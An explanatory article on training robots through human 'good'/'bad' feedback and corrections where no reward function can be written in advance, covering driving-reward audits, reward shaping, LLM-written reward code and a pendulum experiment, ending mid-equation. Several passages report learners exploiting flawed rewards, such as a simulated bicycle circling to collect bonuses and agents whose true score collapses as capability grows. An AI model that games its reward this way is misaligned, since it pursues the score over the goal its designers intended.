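# Coaching robots when the reward function cannot be written in advance

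## Robot tasks whose reward cannot be written in advance

In robot coaching, a person watches a robot practise a task and responds by saying "good" or "bad" or by showing it something better. A learning algorithm uses these responses to shape the robot's behaviour. Coaching is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions, receives numerical scores for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Usually an engineer writes the scoring rule before training starts. Coaching is meant for tasks where nobody can write that rule completely and correctly, such as driving in traffic or searching a damaged building for survivors.

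### Listing actions and scoring situations

The most direct way to program either task is to list the situations and the right action for each, but the list grows too fast. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a street scene (is the signal dark, is there a cyclist on the left, is the road wet) combine into more than a billion situations, and most facts about a real street are matters of degree. Designers therefore write general rules, but robots then encounter cases the designers did not foresee.

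In December 2025 a utility failure cut power to nearly one-third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's rule was to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but occasionally requested a confirmation check before moving on. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. The same procedure had worked in smaller outages. Developers generally program driverless cars to stop when they are unsure (Fortune, 2025), which is sensible for one car but can block a street when a fleet does it at once. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, mentions other recent cases, including cars that failed to stop for school buses and a car that did not detect a stowaway in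 its trunk. After the outage, Waymo issued an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, an example of how rule lists tend to grow in response to individual incidents.

The reward for search and rescue is even harder to write in advance, because no two collapsed buildings leave the same rubble. In *Robot Learning from Feedback*, Broekens describes rescue robots as remote "eyes and hands" for a human operator, who makes the decisions.

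*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains why driving is hard to score, even though the engineer only has to specify the desired outcome rather than prescribe actions. A good drive makes progress, takes little time, avoids collisions, obeys the law, saves fuel, spares the vehicle, suits the passenger and does not harm anyone outside the car. Somebody has to measure each of these and combine them into a single number. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and residents would weight them differently, and the weights may vary by region. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists scoring terms from many published systems, including penalties for braking and jittery steering and small bonuses for every moment without a collision. Some of these terms conflict, since hard braking may prevent a crash but also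 loses points for comfort.

Knox and colleagues used nine published scoring rules to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the rules gave the crash the higher total. It is easy to choose weights that produce this result by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre on a 1,000-metre trip and loses 100 points for a collision. A drive that ends in a crash at 500 metres earns 400 points, while the parked car earns none.

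A larger penalty puts the two drives in the right order but may still permit far too much risk. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the crash scores −500 and a completed trip scores 1,000. If *p* is the chance of completing the trip, driving and staying parked come out equal when

1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*) = 0,

which gives *p* = 1/3. Under this rule a car that crashes on three trips out of five does better than one that stays at home. Knox and colleagues calculated the corresponding break-even point for each of the nine published rules. None of them required safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, which they exempt from real-world standards. They also left out the discounting that nearly all the original papers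 used in training, so the figures describe the task as written and do not predict what each learner would have done.

Knox and colleagues accept that a very heavy penalty can teach the car never to move, because early in training almost every drive ends badly. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives tolerably, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true weight. Either way, somebody still has to know the true weight. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating a driving reward, only a set of manual checks that Knox and colleagues had proposed. It judged it impractical to search by hand for every unwanted behaviour that a rule might encourage.

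Reward functions, like rules, can fail in situations the designer did not foresee, because they give no weight to anything the designer left out. For example, if a reward function scores only progress and collisions, a car that blocks a junction during a power cut loses no more reward than a car that waits at an ordinary red light.

People also apply standards that they cannot state. Most passengers can tell a considerate merge from a rude one, but few could give a formula for the difference. Knox and colleagues note that people find it difficult to score drives consistently, though they can sometimes judge easily which of two is better. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how developers now train models to score qualities that are hard to capture in fixed rules. Human judgement also played a part when developers wrote the rules by hand. Knox and colleagues asked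 researchers how they had chosen their driving rewards, and all eight teams that answered had adjusted the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied with the learned driving. These researchers watched a robot learn and reacted to it, but they could correct its behaviour only by rewriting the formula and training it again.

### States, rewards and values

At each moment the robot is in a state, meaning everything about the situation that its program takes into account. For a search robot this might be its position, the map so far, the battery level and the camera image. The robot then takes an action, such as turning left. The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. A policy that involves chance assigns a probability to every action.

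The reward function is the scoring rule. It gives a number to each state or action, and the robot learns to maximise the discounted sum of those numbers:

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the next step, *r*₂ is the reward for the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at *r*₂₀ counts for about 0.135. With γ = 0, only *r*₁ counts.

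The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the robot can expect from that state onwards under its policy. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, write it *V*(*s*), and they write *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the expected sum when the robot first takes action *a* and then follows its policy. The advantage of an action, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), is how much better the action is than what the policy achieves on average in that state. If a robot one step from its goal chooses with equal probability between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, the state has a value of 0.5, so the actions have advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 respectively.

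A search robot that earns a point only when it finds a survivor has a sparse reward, so most attempts provide no information. When the robot does earn the point, perhaps after forty minutes, the algorithm has to work out which of several thousand earlier turns led to the success. This problem is called credit assignment. Designers often try to help by adding rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping, but this can change what the robot learns.

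### A chain of twenty states

For robots, a task is learnable in practice if a given learner can acquire it from the signals it receives within a feasible number of attempts. The same task can be learnable from one kind of signal but not from another.

A robot has to pass through a chain of 20 states, and the only reward is a 1 at the end. In each state it has two actions. The correct one moves it to the next state, and the wrong one returns it to the start. A coin toss beforehand decides which action is correct in each state. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) points out that if the same action were correct everywhere, a neural network could learn "always go right" and solve the whole chain at once.

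A robot that chooses at random completes the chain in one of every 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts. This takes about 2.1 million actions on average, or 24 days without a pause at one action per second. If the robot relies on the reward alone, it does not improve in the meantime. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) works through a similar task for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of *Q* for every state and action. If all the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the first complete success. Adding ten states to the chain multiplies the expected number of attempts by 1,024.

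If a coach marks every action right or wrong, one mark shows which of the two actions is right in that state. A learner that stores the marks therefore makes at most one mistake in each of the 20 states. In the worst case, it needs 21 attempts and 230 actions, which take under four minutes. On average, it makes 10 mistakes, since half of its first guesses are right.

The comparison overstates the benefit of a coach in one respect. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that learners need exponentially many attempts when they do not adapt their exploration to what they have found. In this chain, a robot can already recognize a mistake because it returns to the start. If it recorded where each action led and sought out unvisited states, it would also make at most 20 mistakes without a coach.

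The coach becomes hard to replace when a wrong action looks like progress. If the chain becomes a maze in which both actions always lead to new junctions, and the reward is at one of the 1,048,576 ends, even a robot that never repeats a route must try about half a million of them on average. A coached robot that starts again after every "wrong" still makes at most 20 mistakes. Driving is more like the maze than the chain in this respect, because a poor choice of lane seldom puts the car back where it started.

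Whitehead (1991) proved more general results of this kind. He considered a learner that explores at random in a regular space of states, where each action moves it nearer to the goal, further away or neither. If steps away from the goal are even slightly more likely than steps towards it, the search time grows exponentially with the maximum distance to the goal. If an external critic watches the learner and marks some of its actions, the search time grows at most in proportion to the number of states. The critic need not comment on everything, since halving the share of marked actions only doubles the upper limit. If the learner can also undo an action that the critic has rejected, the expected time depends on the length of the solution and not on the size of the space. In the chain, a learner that could go straight back to the state where it made a mistake, instead of starting over, would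 need at most 60 actions, because each of the 20 states would take at most a wrong action, a step back and the right action. Whitehead's proofs assume that actions have predictable effects and that the critic always recognises the best action, and a driving instructor can guarantee neither.

### Coaching and its neighbours

A coach is a person who watches the robot and gives it feedback as it learns. Many papers call this person a "trainer" or "teacher." The feedback may be binary, such as good or bad, or it may be a correction, which shows or names a better action. A correction can include briefly taking over the controls.

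Demonstration is more demanding for the person, who has to perform the task or steer the robot through it. Najar and Chetouani distinguish it from advice, which does not require the person to execute the task. This difference matters for a robot with thirty joints, because few of the people who could judge its performance could also operate it. The distinction is less clear for corrections, since a person who takes over the controls for two seconds is giving a very short demonstration.

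Comparing pairs of attempts is closer to coaching, and Najar and Chetouani class it as a form of evaluative feedback. A person picks the better of two recorded attempts, and an algorithm infers a reward function from many such choices. A coach, by contrast, responds to what the robot has just done, while it is still learning, and needs no second attempt for comparison.

A fixed reward function scores every step of every attempt with nobody present and almost no added work, and it scores the same step the same way each time. Coaching lacks these advantages, but a coach can judge unforeseen situations as they occur.

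### How the word entered robotics

In 2003, Nakatani, Suzuki and Hashimoto published a "subjective-evaluation oriented teaching scheme" for a two-legged humanoid robot. They used a person's judgement of the robot's balance and walking in designing its controller. Although their title uses the word "teaching", Riley, Ude and colleagues (2006) described the work as coaching in *Coaching* and remarked that it was a tool for specialists.

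Riley and colleagues wanted a system that anyone could use, so they started from research on how people coach each other. Several studies had found that showing learners a videotape often did not improve their movements, perhaps because viewers cannot tell which details matter. Spoken instructions worked better, especially with a demonstration. Their system therefore gave the coach commands such as "higher", "faster", "smoother", "further" and "bend", mostly as buttons with sliders. Each command had a transformation function, a small program that changes the movement accordingly. "Smoother" applies a moving average to the joint angles, and the slider sets the width of the average. "Higher" is more complicated because several joints can raise an arm. The program rotates each candidate joint a little in both directions and calculates how far a point on the arm would rise. In one exchange, two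 shoulder rotations raised the point and a third did not affect its height, so the program prompted the coach to choose between the first two.

The student was a humanoid robot with 30 independently movable joints (degrees of freedom). To teach it to throw a ball into a basket, a coach wearing coloured markers demonstrated the throw in front of cameras. The recording was too noisy for the robot to execute. The coaches cut out the relevant part, applied "smoother" several times, sped the movement up, used "higher" to lengthen the throw and set the moment of release. This improved the throw, but it succeeded only after they restricted the movement to the joints that mattered most. They also used "higher" to adjust an existing catching behaviour, because catching the ball lower gave the robot more time to plan.

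Nobody had to write code or enter a velocity during these sessions, although adding a new command required a programmer. The coaches were the researchers themselves, and they report no success rates and no comparison with ordinary programming, so the claim that non-specialists could do the same remained untested. The coaches edited a stored movement instead of having the robot learn by trial and error, and they had to coach the throw again when they moved the basket.

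Hirokawa and Suzuki (2010), in *Coaching to Enhance the Online Behavior Learning of a Robotic Agent*, limited the vocabulary to "good" and "bad" and combined it with reinforcement learning, using an algorithm that revises the reward function as the signals come in. According to the project page, UTAIL's *Coaching Robots with Subjective Feedbacks*, it is often impractical to design an evaluation function beforehand because it would have to cover the whole state space. The signals should also be as simple as possible, because detailed instructions about one task make a method less useful for others. The page uses "teaching" for methods that require an adequate evaluation function in advance, and "coaching" for those in which the robot acquires the behaviour and the evaluation function together, the latter as a model of the trainer. Few others keep to this distinction, but it describes the problem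 well. The laboratory, at the University of Tsukuba, lists a private company from the automobile industry as its partner.

The meaning of "coaching" has since broadened again. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for robots, trains its robots through what it calls "coaching with corrections" and through practice with reinforcement learning. It wants to make them reliable at tasks they can complete only some of the time.

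### Late signals and wrong signals

The coach in the 20-state example responded instantly and was never wrong. Real coaches need time to see what happened and respond. If a coach takes one second to react and the car is travelling at 108 kilometres per hour, the car is 30 metres further on when the "bad" arrives. In the chain, suppose the coach's marks arrive just one step late. The robot errs in state 7, returns to the start and takes the right action there, and then receives the "wrong" meant for state 7. A learner that applies each mark to its latest action will record the correct choice as a mistake. Whitehead also noted that by the time the critic's mark arrives, the learner is already in a neighbouring state, where the mark is of no use. He thought the loss would be smaller where neighbouring states call for similar actions, since a mark meant for one state then helps in the next.

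Coaches also make errors. Suppose 5 per cent of the marks in the chain are wrong, at random, and the learner trusts the first mark it receives in each state. It records all 20 states correctly only 36 per cent of the time, and otherwise it keeps returning to the start. Taking the majority of three marks per state raises this to 86 per cent but requires three times as many marks. Repetition helps less when the errors are not random, because a coach who misunderstands a situation will probably mark it wrongly every time. Whitehead warned that a poor critic biases the learner in the wrong direction, although the learners in his simulations coped well with noisy and missing marks.

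A trainer's signal can also mean something other than a score, even when it is prompt and correct. Broekens reports that people who train robots use the same signals to praise what has just happened, to encourage what they hope will happen next, and to direct the robot's attention. If a trainer says "good" as a search robot approaches the right door, the word may refer to a turn the robot has not yet made. Broekens therefore warns against equating human feedback with reward. An algorithm can add the signal to the task's own reward, use it as the target when estimating values, or add it to values learned another way. Broekens considered it an open question which works best.

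## What reward shaping can and cannot repair

Extra rewards along the way can teach a robot the wrong task even when each looks sensible. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance and then to reach a goal. A rider that can barely balance almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, so they gave it a bonus for driving towards the goal, but no penalty for driving away. The rider learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In his lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation that the reward function had rewarded this behaviour.

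Suppose the rider gets +1 for each step nearer to the goal and nothing for a step back. One step forward and one step back leave it where it was, with one more point. Riding straight to a goal 100 steps away earns 100 points in bonuses and ends the ride, while shuttling back and forth for 1,000 steps earns 500 and lets the rider continue. Without discounting or a time limit, a rider that shuttles for long enough will collect more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

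A penalty for every step does not necessarily remove the incentive to loop. In Klassen's example, each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so stepping forward and back still adds up to a gain of 1 each time.

### Bonuses that cancel

The obvious repair is to take back the bonus when the rider retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method. The designer gives every state *s* a score Φ(*s*), its potential. When the robot moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives its normal reward plus

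*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The robot gains the potential of the state it enters, discounted by one step, and loses the potential of the state it leaves.

To find what this adds over a whole attempt, start in state *s*₀ and discount each extra reward as usual:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(*s*₁). The second bracket, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(*s*₁), so the two cancel. The terms in Φ(*s*₂) cancel in the same way, and so on down the line. After *n* steps all that remains is

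γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

If the attempt ends in a state with a potential of zero, the first term disappears. In a task that never ends, it shrinks towards zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(*s*₀), whatever the robot did. Every policy's total from that starting state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, and a policy that was nearly best is still nearly best.

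The rider's loop now yields no net reward. If the farther position has a potential of 0, the nearer one has a potential of 1, and γ = 0.9, the step forward yields 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The step back yields 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later, so the two rewards cancel.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward that does not come from a potential may make an inferior policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to such rewards.

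The requirement that the final state have zero potential is easy to overlook. Suppose a designer uses the number of metres travelled as a car's potential, with no discounting, and the car crashes after 500 metres. If the crash site keeps its potential of 500, the car keeps 500 points in bonuses that a parked car never receives. Setting the potential to zero wherever a trip ends, including at a crash, cancels those points.

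### Where a useful potential comes from

If shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it can help only by letting the robot find that policy faster. In the chain of 20 states, suppose the potential is minus the number of steps left, again without discounting. The right action then gives an immediate reward of at least 1, while the wrong one gives zero or less. The formula supplies the same instant marks that the coach gave, and the task becomes easy. In the maze version, where every action leads to a new junction, the designer could write such a formula only if they already knew which junctions lead to the reward.

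Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. Then the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the robot needs to look only one step ahead. But those values are what the robot is trying to learn, so designers have to use estimates. Ng and colleagues tested one in a grid where a move succeeded 80 per cent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate how many moves were left, and used the negative of that number as the potential. Learning sped up, even when they halved the estimate. In a harder grid, where the robot had to collect four numbered flags in order, the potential depended on how many it already had.

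Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a robot that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as a robot without them whose initial *Q* estimates already include the potential. Φ is therefore a first guess about which states are promising. A good guess speeds up learning, and a bad one slows it until experience corrects the estimates. Guessing is easy on grids, and according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most studies of the method had used grids and other small systems, while robotics had relied mainly on ordinary shaping, which lacks the guarantee.

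A person can also provide the guidance by performing the task. Suay (2016) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from demonstrations, then added the inferred reward to the task's own. In a simulated maze and a Mario video game, this method learned faster and reached better final performance than earlier methods of learning from demonstrations. The method requires somebody who can do the task, and both test tasks already had a reward.

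No choice of potential can correct that original reward. In the earlier example, a crash halfway through a 1,000-metre trip scored 400 points and staying parked scored 0. If the shaping potential is minus the remaining distance, both cars start at −1,000, so both totals rise by 1,000, to 1,400 and 1,000. The crash still scores 400 points more, and with shaping the car may learn to prefer it sooner. If the original reward doesn't account for a blocked junction, the final ranking under the shaped reward won't either.

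### An audit of driving rewards

Safe shaping assumes that the designer has written down the true reward and kept the hints separate. Knox and colleagues examined whether researchers working on autonomous driving had done this. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the authors for details the papers left out. They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means that the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

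| Check | What it asks | Result for driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; 2 more arguably did |
| Order of preference | Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Tolerance of risk | How often may the car crash before parking is better? | All 9 allowed more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
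| Loopholes | Does bad behaviour earn more than the same drive without it? | No catastrophic cases; one milder case |
| Missing attributes | Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust it to improve what the robot learned? | All 8 teams that answered |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the problem, such as the discount factor? | 9 of 10 |

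The shaping terms rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably. In a racing game, one team found that its car did not take the fastest line because the reward kept it in the middle of the track. Of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping, none separated the shaping terms from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping. Knox and colleagues admit that their classification is partly subjective, because there is no agreed true reward for driving to compare with.

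They distinguish such hints from outcomes that people care about, such as fuel costs. If fuel has the correct weight, saving it can be the right decision even when something else gets worse. Staying in the centre of the lane has no value in itself, so a car that gives up safety or time to do so has driven worse.

Even with the hints removed, someone still has to write the true reward. Knox and colleagues tried to define three parts of it and had trouble with each. For progress, they considered rewarding the share of the route completed. But a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway would then score the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, and Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or imprisonment, which have no common unit. Measuring passenger comfort might require surveys, which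 are biased and would annoy people if they came after every ride.

Knox and colleagues were more hopeful about expressing everything in money. Government agencies already place a value on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. Using such figures would settle some of the weights in the reward function. Knox and colleagues do not claim to have produced a complete driving reward this way, and a price for collisions does not determine the value of a considerate merge.

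### Experts and a simple grid

Driving might be an unusually hard case, so Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people a task with a known objective. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

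Participants could have used a correct reward from the start, 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the learning algorithms on offer could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of them added shaping, and 53 per cent submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. A reward can therefore pass its designer's tests with the food and water in one arrangement and fail when they are moved. Of the 30 submissions, 25 worked with the two in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked with them in opposite corners.

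One participant gave 1 for having neither need, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both, reasoning that thirst was worse than hunger. Under these numbers the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for ever, because each step there gives a reward of 0.3, while walking to the food risks thirst on the way. The algorithm adds up rewards over time, so small rewards for a halfway condition soon accumulate, even though the ranking of the four conditions looks reasonable. The bicycle loop has the same cause. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants scored conditions one at a time in this way, and only about 30 per cent mentioned accumulation. People who train robots with praise are similarly short-sighted, which can also create loops.

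Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward function that works for one learner works for another. They trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions, changing only the discount factor (γ) or the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the estimates. Agreement between the rankings of reward functions under different settings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function produced between 87,000 and 102,000 steps without hunger over a training run with γ = 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 with γ = 0.99. A designer who adjusts a reward until the robot behaves well may be fitting it to that particular learner.

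The human results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Of 22 participants whose final reward worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier version that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. But Booth and colleagues had offered a bonus for the best combination of reward and algorithm, so participants had good reason to tune one to the other. Most of the "experts" were students, each participant had an hour, and the study used only one grid world. The 53 per cent is the study's most worrying result for robotics, because these people knew the objective exactly and had only four numbers to choose.

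### Reward code written by language models

People no longer have to choose the numbers in a reward function themselves, because a language model can turn an instruction into reward code, read a report of what the robot did and revise the code. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning methods, notes that reward code for simulated robots is already on the internet, so we can reasonably expect a model to write variations for new behaviours. Eureka, a system from 2023, made the approach well known. It used GPT-4 to write a batch of reward functions, trained a simulated robot with each one and returned the results to the model for another round. According to the survey, Eureka designed better rewards than humans did for complex skills on a variety of robot bodies.

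This answers part of the criticism of trial and error. The participants in Booth's study tried about four reward functions each. A program with enough computing power can try many more and could test each with several learning algorithms and layouts, which hardly anyone has the patience to do by hand. A user who dislikes the result can describe the fault in ordinary language instead of searching for the weight that caused it.

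*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a physical robot. It used reward functions from language models to train a four-fingered hand with touch sensors, in simulation, to rotate objects in its grip. On the real hand, the resulting policies turned objects faster and more stably than policies trained with a reward that people had carefully tuned. Where engineers can simulate a task and measure its result, the difficulty of writing reward code is now a weak reason to bring in a coach.

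*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes a different kind of test, on a mobile robot called the CASBOT W1. People steered the robot by remote control through three tasks, including picking up a cube and lifting a pot, and recorded equal numbers of successes and failures. The researchers then scored the recordings with generated reward functions. When they compared a success with a failure, the success received a higher average reward per step in about 96.5 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They did not train a robot with these rewards in this test, partly to avoid damaging the hardware.

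A reward can pass this test and still have the bicycle's fault. With +1 for each step nearer and nothing for a step back, a straight ride averages 1 per step and riding back and forth averages 0.5, so the good ride scores higher. A learner that maximises the total would still prefer to go back and forth, because it can do so for longer. Recordings by human operators are also unlikely to include such behaviour, since nobody steering a robot towards a pot has a reason to circle it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that stronger learners can make this kind of error worse. At certain levels of capability, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly and their score on the true objective fell sharply. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) is about diagnosing and refining model-written rewards in tasks where reward is sparse.

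These systems still depend on human judgement. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an expert first has to describe the environment in code, so that a reward function can refer to things such as the position of a cube. The reward function cannot score anything this description leaves out. In Eureka, people also supplied the task score that the program used to choose among its candidates. For rotating an object, that score can be how far the object turns. In the CASBOT test, people produced the examples of success and failure, which are easy to tell apart in tasks like lifting a pot.

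Driving has no such simple score. *REvolve* (2025) used language models to write reward functions for simulated driving and other tasks, and used human feedback on the robots' behaviour to choose which functions to keep and improve. People no longer had to write a formula, but they still had to watch the car and judge how it drove. Their feedback could change its driving only after the language model had rewritten the reward and training had started again.

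## The Tsukuba pendulum: building a reward from good and bad

In Hirokawa and Suzuki's coaching method, a person's "good" or "bad" changes the reward function while the robot is still practising, so nobody has to stop the training, rewrite the function and start again. Hirokawa (廣川) describes the method in full and tests it on a pendulum in a 2014 doctoral thesis, *人間機械系の相互作用特性の理解に基づく行動学習支援に関する研究*.

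The pendulum is a single rod that hangs from the hand of a robot arm with six joints. Each attempt lasts 30 seconds and starts with the rod pointing straight down. The robot has to swing the rod up and keep it within 5 degrees of upright. It can move the rod only by moving the arm, so it has to swing the rod back and forth, a little higher each time. The learner controls a joint in the upper arm and observes the rod's angle and angular velocity. It needs the velocity because the angle is the same whether the rod is swinging through its lowest point or hanging there at rest.

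### Three hand-made rewards

Before using any coaches, Hirokawa trained the same learner with three ordinary reward functions. The first gave a reward everywhere, the second only in some regions and the third only at the goal. The score for each attempt was the number of seconds the rod spent within 5 degrees of upright. The robot learned at very different speeds with the three rewards, and with the goal-only reward it had still not managed the task after 100 attempts.

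This is the sparse reward problem again. Random movements leave the rod near the bottom, and nothing rewards the robot for building up the swing. The second reward function had the same gap around the starting position. Some algorithms pass a late reward back to the states that came before it, but Hirokawa points out that they assume a reward arrives within a reasonable time.

Hirokawa proposes that a coach supply the missing rewards between start and goal as the robot reaches each part of the way. The pendulum hardly needs a coach, because the reward defined everywhere was a simple function of the rod's angle, but it is a convenient test of the idea.

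### Which moment the coach meant

The coach can respond at any time. To coach the real arm, a person looked at it through a screen with a camera on the back and drew a circle or a cross over its image with a pen. Software recognised the symbol and sent "good" or "bad" to the robot.

The algorithm then has to work out what the coach was responding to. To measure how late the signals would be, Hirokawa asked four men in their twenties to watch an agent in continuous motion and respond when they recognised a particular sequence of movements. All four responded within one second, and their average delays were similar. In *A lesson from subjective computing*, a philosophical paper that discusses the same experiments, Grüneberg and Suzuki put the delays between 300 and 800 milliseconds.

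These limits define a time window. If *T*₁ is the shortest delay and *T*₂ the longest, a signal at time *t* refers to the states

*X* = {*x*(*t* − *T*₂), …, *x*(*t* − *T*₁)},

where each *x* is an angle and a velocity. The algorithm ignores everything outside the window. For a car at 108 kilometres per hour, a window of 300 to 800 milliseconds would attach the coach's "bad" to a stretch of road between 9 and 24 metres behind the car.

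The window corrects for the typical delay but cannot pick out a single moment. If the robot records its state 20 times a second, 11 states share the credit for each signal. The faster the rod turns, the wider the range of angles those states cover. At 60 degrees per second the rod turns 30 degrees during the window, but at 600 degrees per second, the highest speed in one version of the learner, it turns 300 degrees, so praise for a very fast swing covers most of a full turn.

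Coaches also make mistakes, so the algorithm compares each signal with earlier ones. Hirokawa assumes that a coach will respond to similar situations in similar ways. According to Grüneberg and Suzuki, if a new signal contradicts the earlier ones, the algorithm treats it as irrelevant and leaves the reward function unchanged. This gives some protection against accidental signals but none against consistent misjudgements.

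### Praise that fades

Hirokawa built two versions of the method. The simpler one divides the angles and velocities into cells, 720 in simulation and 180 on the real arm, and estimates a value for each cell.

When a signal arrives, the algorithm fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves, to the states in the window. The result, *P*ᵢ(*x*), is high where those states cluster and close to zero elsewhere. The algorithm then combines the last few signals into a reward:

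*r*(*x*) = min over *i* in *C* of e^(−τ/*T*) *P*ᵢ(*x*).

Here *C* is the set of signals being compared, τ is the time since a signal arrived and *T* sets how quickly its influence fades.

Taking the minimum checks that the signals are consistent. Suppose three recent signals give one state scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another state scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0. If we ignore the fading, the first state gets a reward of 0.4 and the second gets nothing, although two of its three scores are high. A stray signal therefore cannot create a reward by itself, but it could cancel one that the other signals support.

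The coach's reward joins *r*_init, the initial reward function that the designer supplied, and the robot updates its values with

δ = *r* + *r*_init + γ*V*(*s*ᵢ) − *V*(*s*ᵢ₋₁),

*V*(*s*ᵢ) ← *V*(*s*ᵢ) + αδ.

Here δ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than predicted, and α is the learning rate. The equations are as Hirokawa prints them, but in the standard form of this update, the second line changes the value of the state the robot has just left, *s*ᵢ₋₁.

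In this test, an attempt succeeded if the rod came within 5 degrees of upright at any point in the 30 seconds. The robot learned to succeed with a coach, both in simulation and on the real arm, but never succeeded in either without one. A rod that swung straight over the top would also pass, so a success shows that the robot could swing the rod up, not that it could balance it. On the real arm, the learner could hardly have aimed for precise balance, because each cell covered 20 degrees, twice the width of the target range.

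Hirokawa also mapped the reward function after 100, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 simulated attempts. The region of high reward moved gradually from the starting position to the goal, as the coach responded to what the robot could do at each stage. The fading probably helped, because praise for the first small swings would have lost its influence once the coach stopped repeating it. But if the simulation runs at normal speed, 3,000 attempts of 30 seconds take 25 hours, which is a lot to ask of a coach.

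### Building a slope and clearing it

The second version works with continuous angles and velocities. It represents the reward as a sum of overlapping bumps, known as radial basis functions:

*r*(*x*) = *r*_init(*x*) + Σₖ *w*ₖ*b*ₖ(*x*).

Each bump *b*ₖ is centred on an angle and velocity, μₖ, and its weight *w*ₖ sets its height. Changing *w*ₖ changes the reward near μₖ but not at distant states.

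After a "good", the algorithm takes the *n* states in the window and works backwards from the latest, *x*ₙ, to the earliest, *x*₁. For each one it calculates

δₖ = λⁿ⁻ᵏ*R* + γ*r*(*x*ₖ) − *r*(*x*ₖ₋₁),

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + αδₖ*b*ᵢ(*x*ₖ).

*R* is the immediate reward for the coach's signal, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, makes the credit smaller for earlier states.

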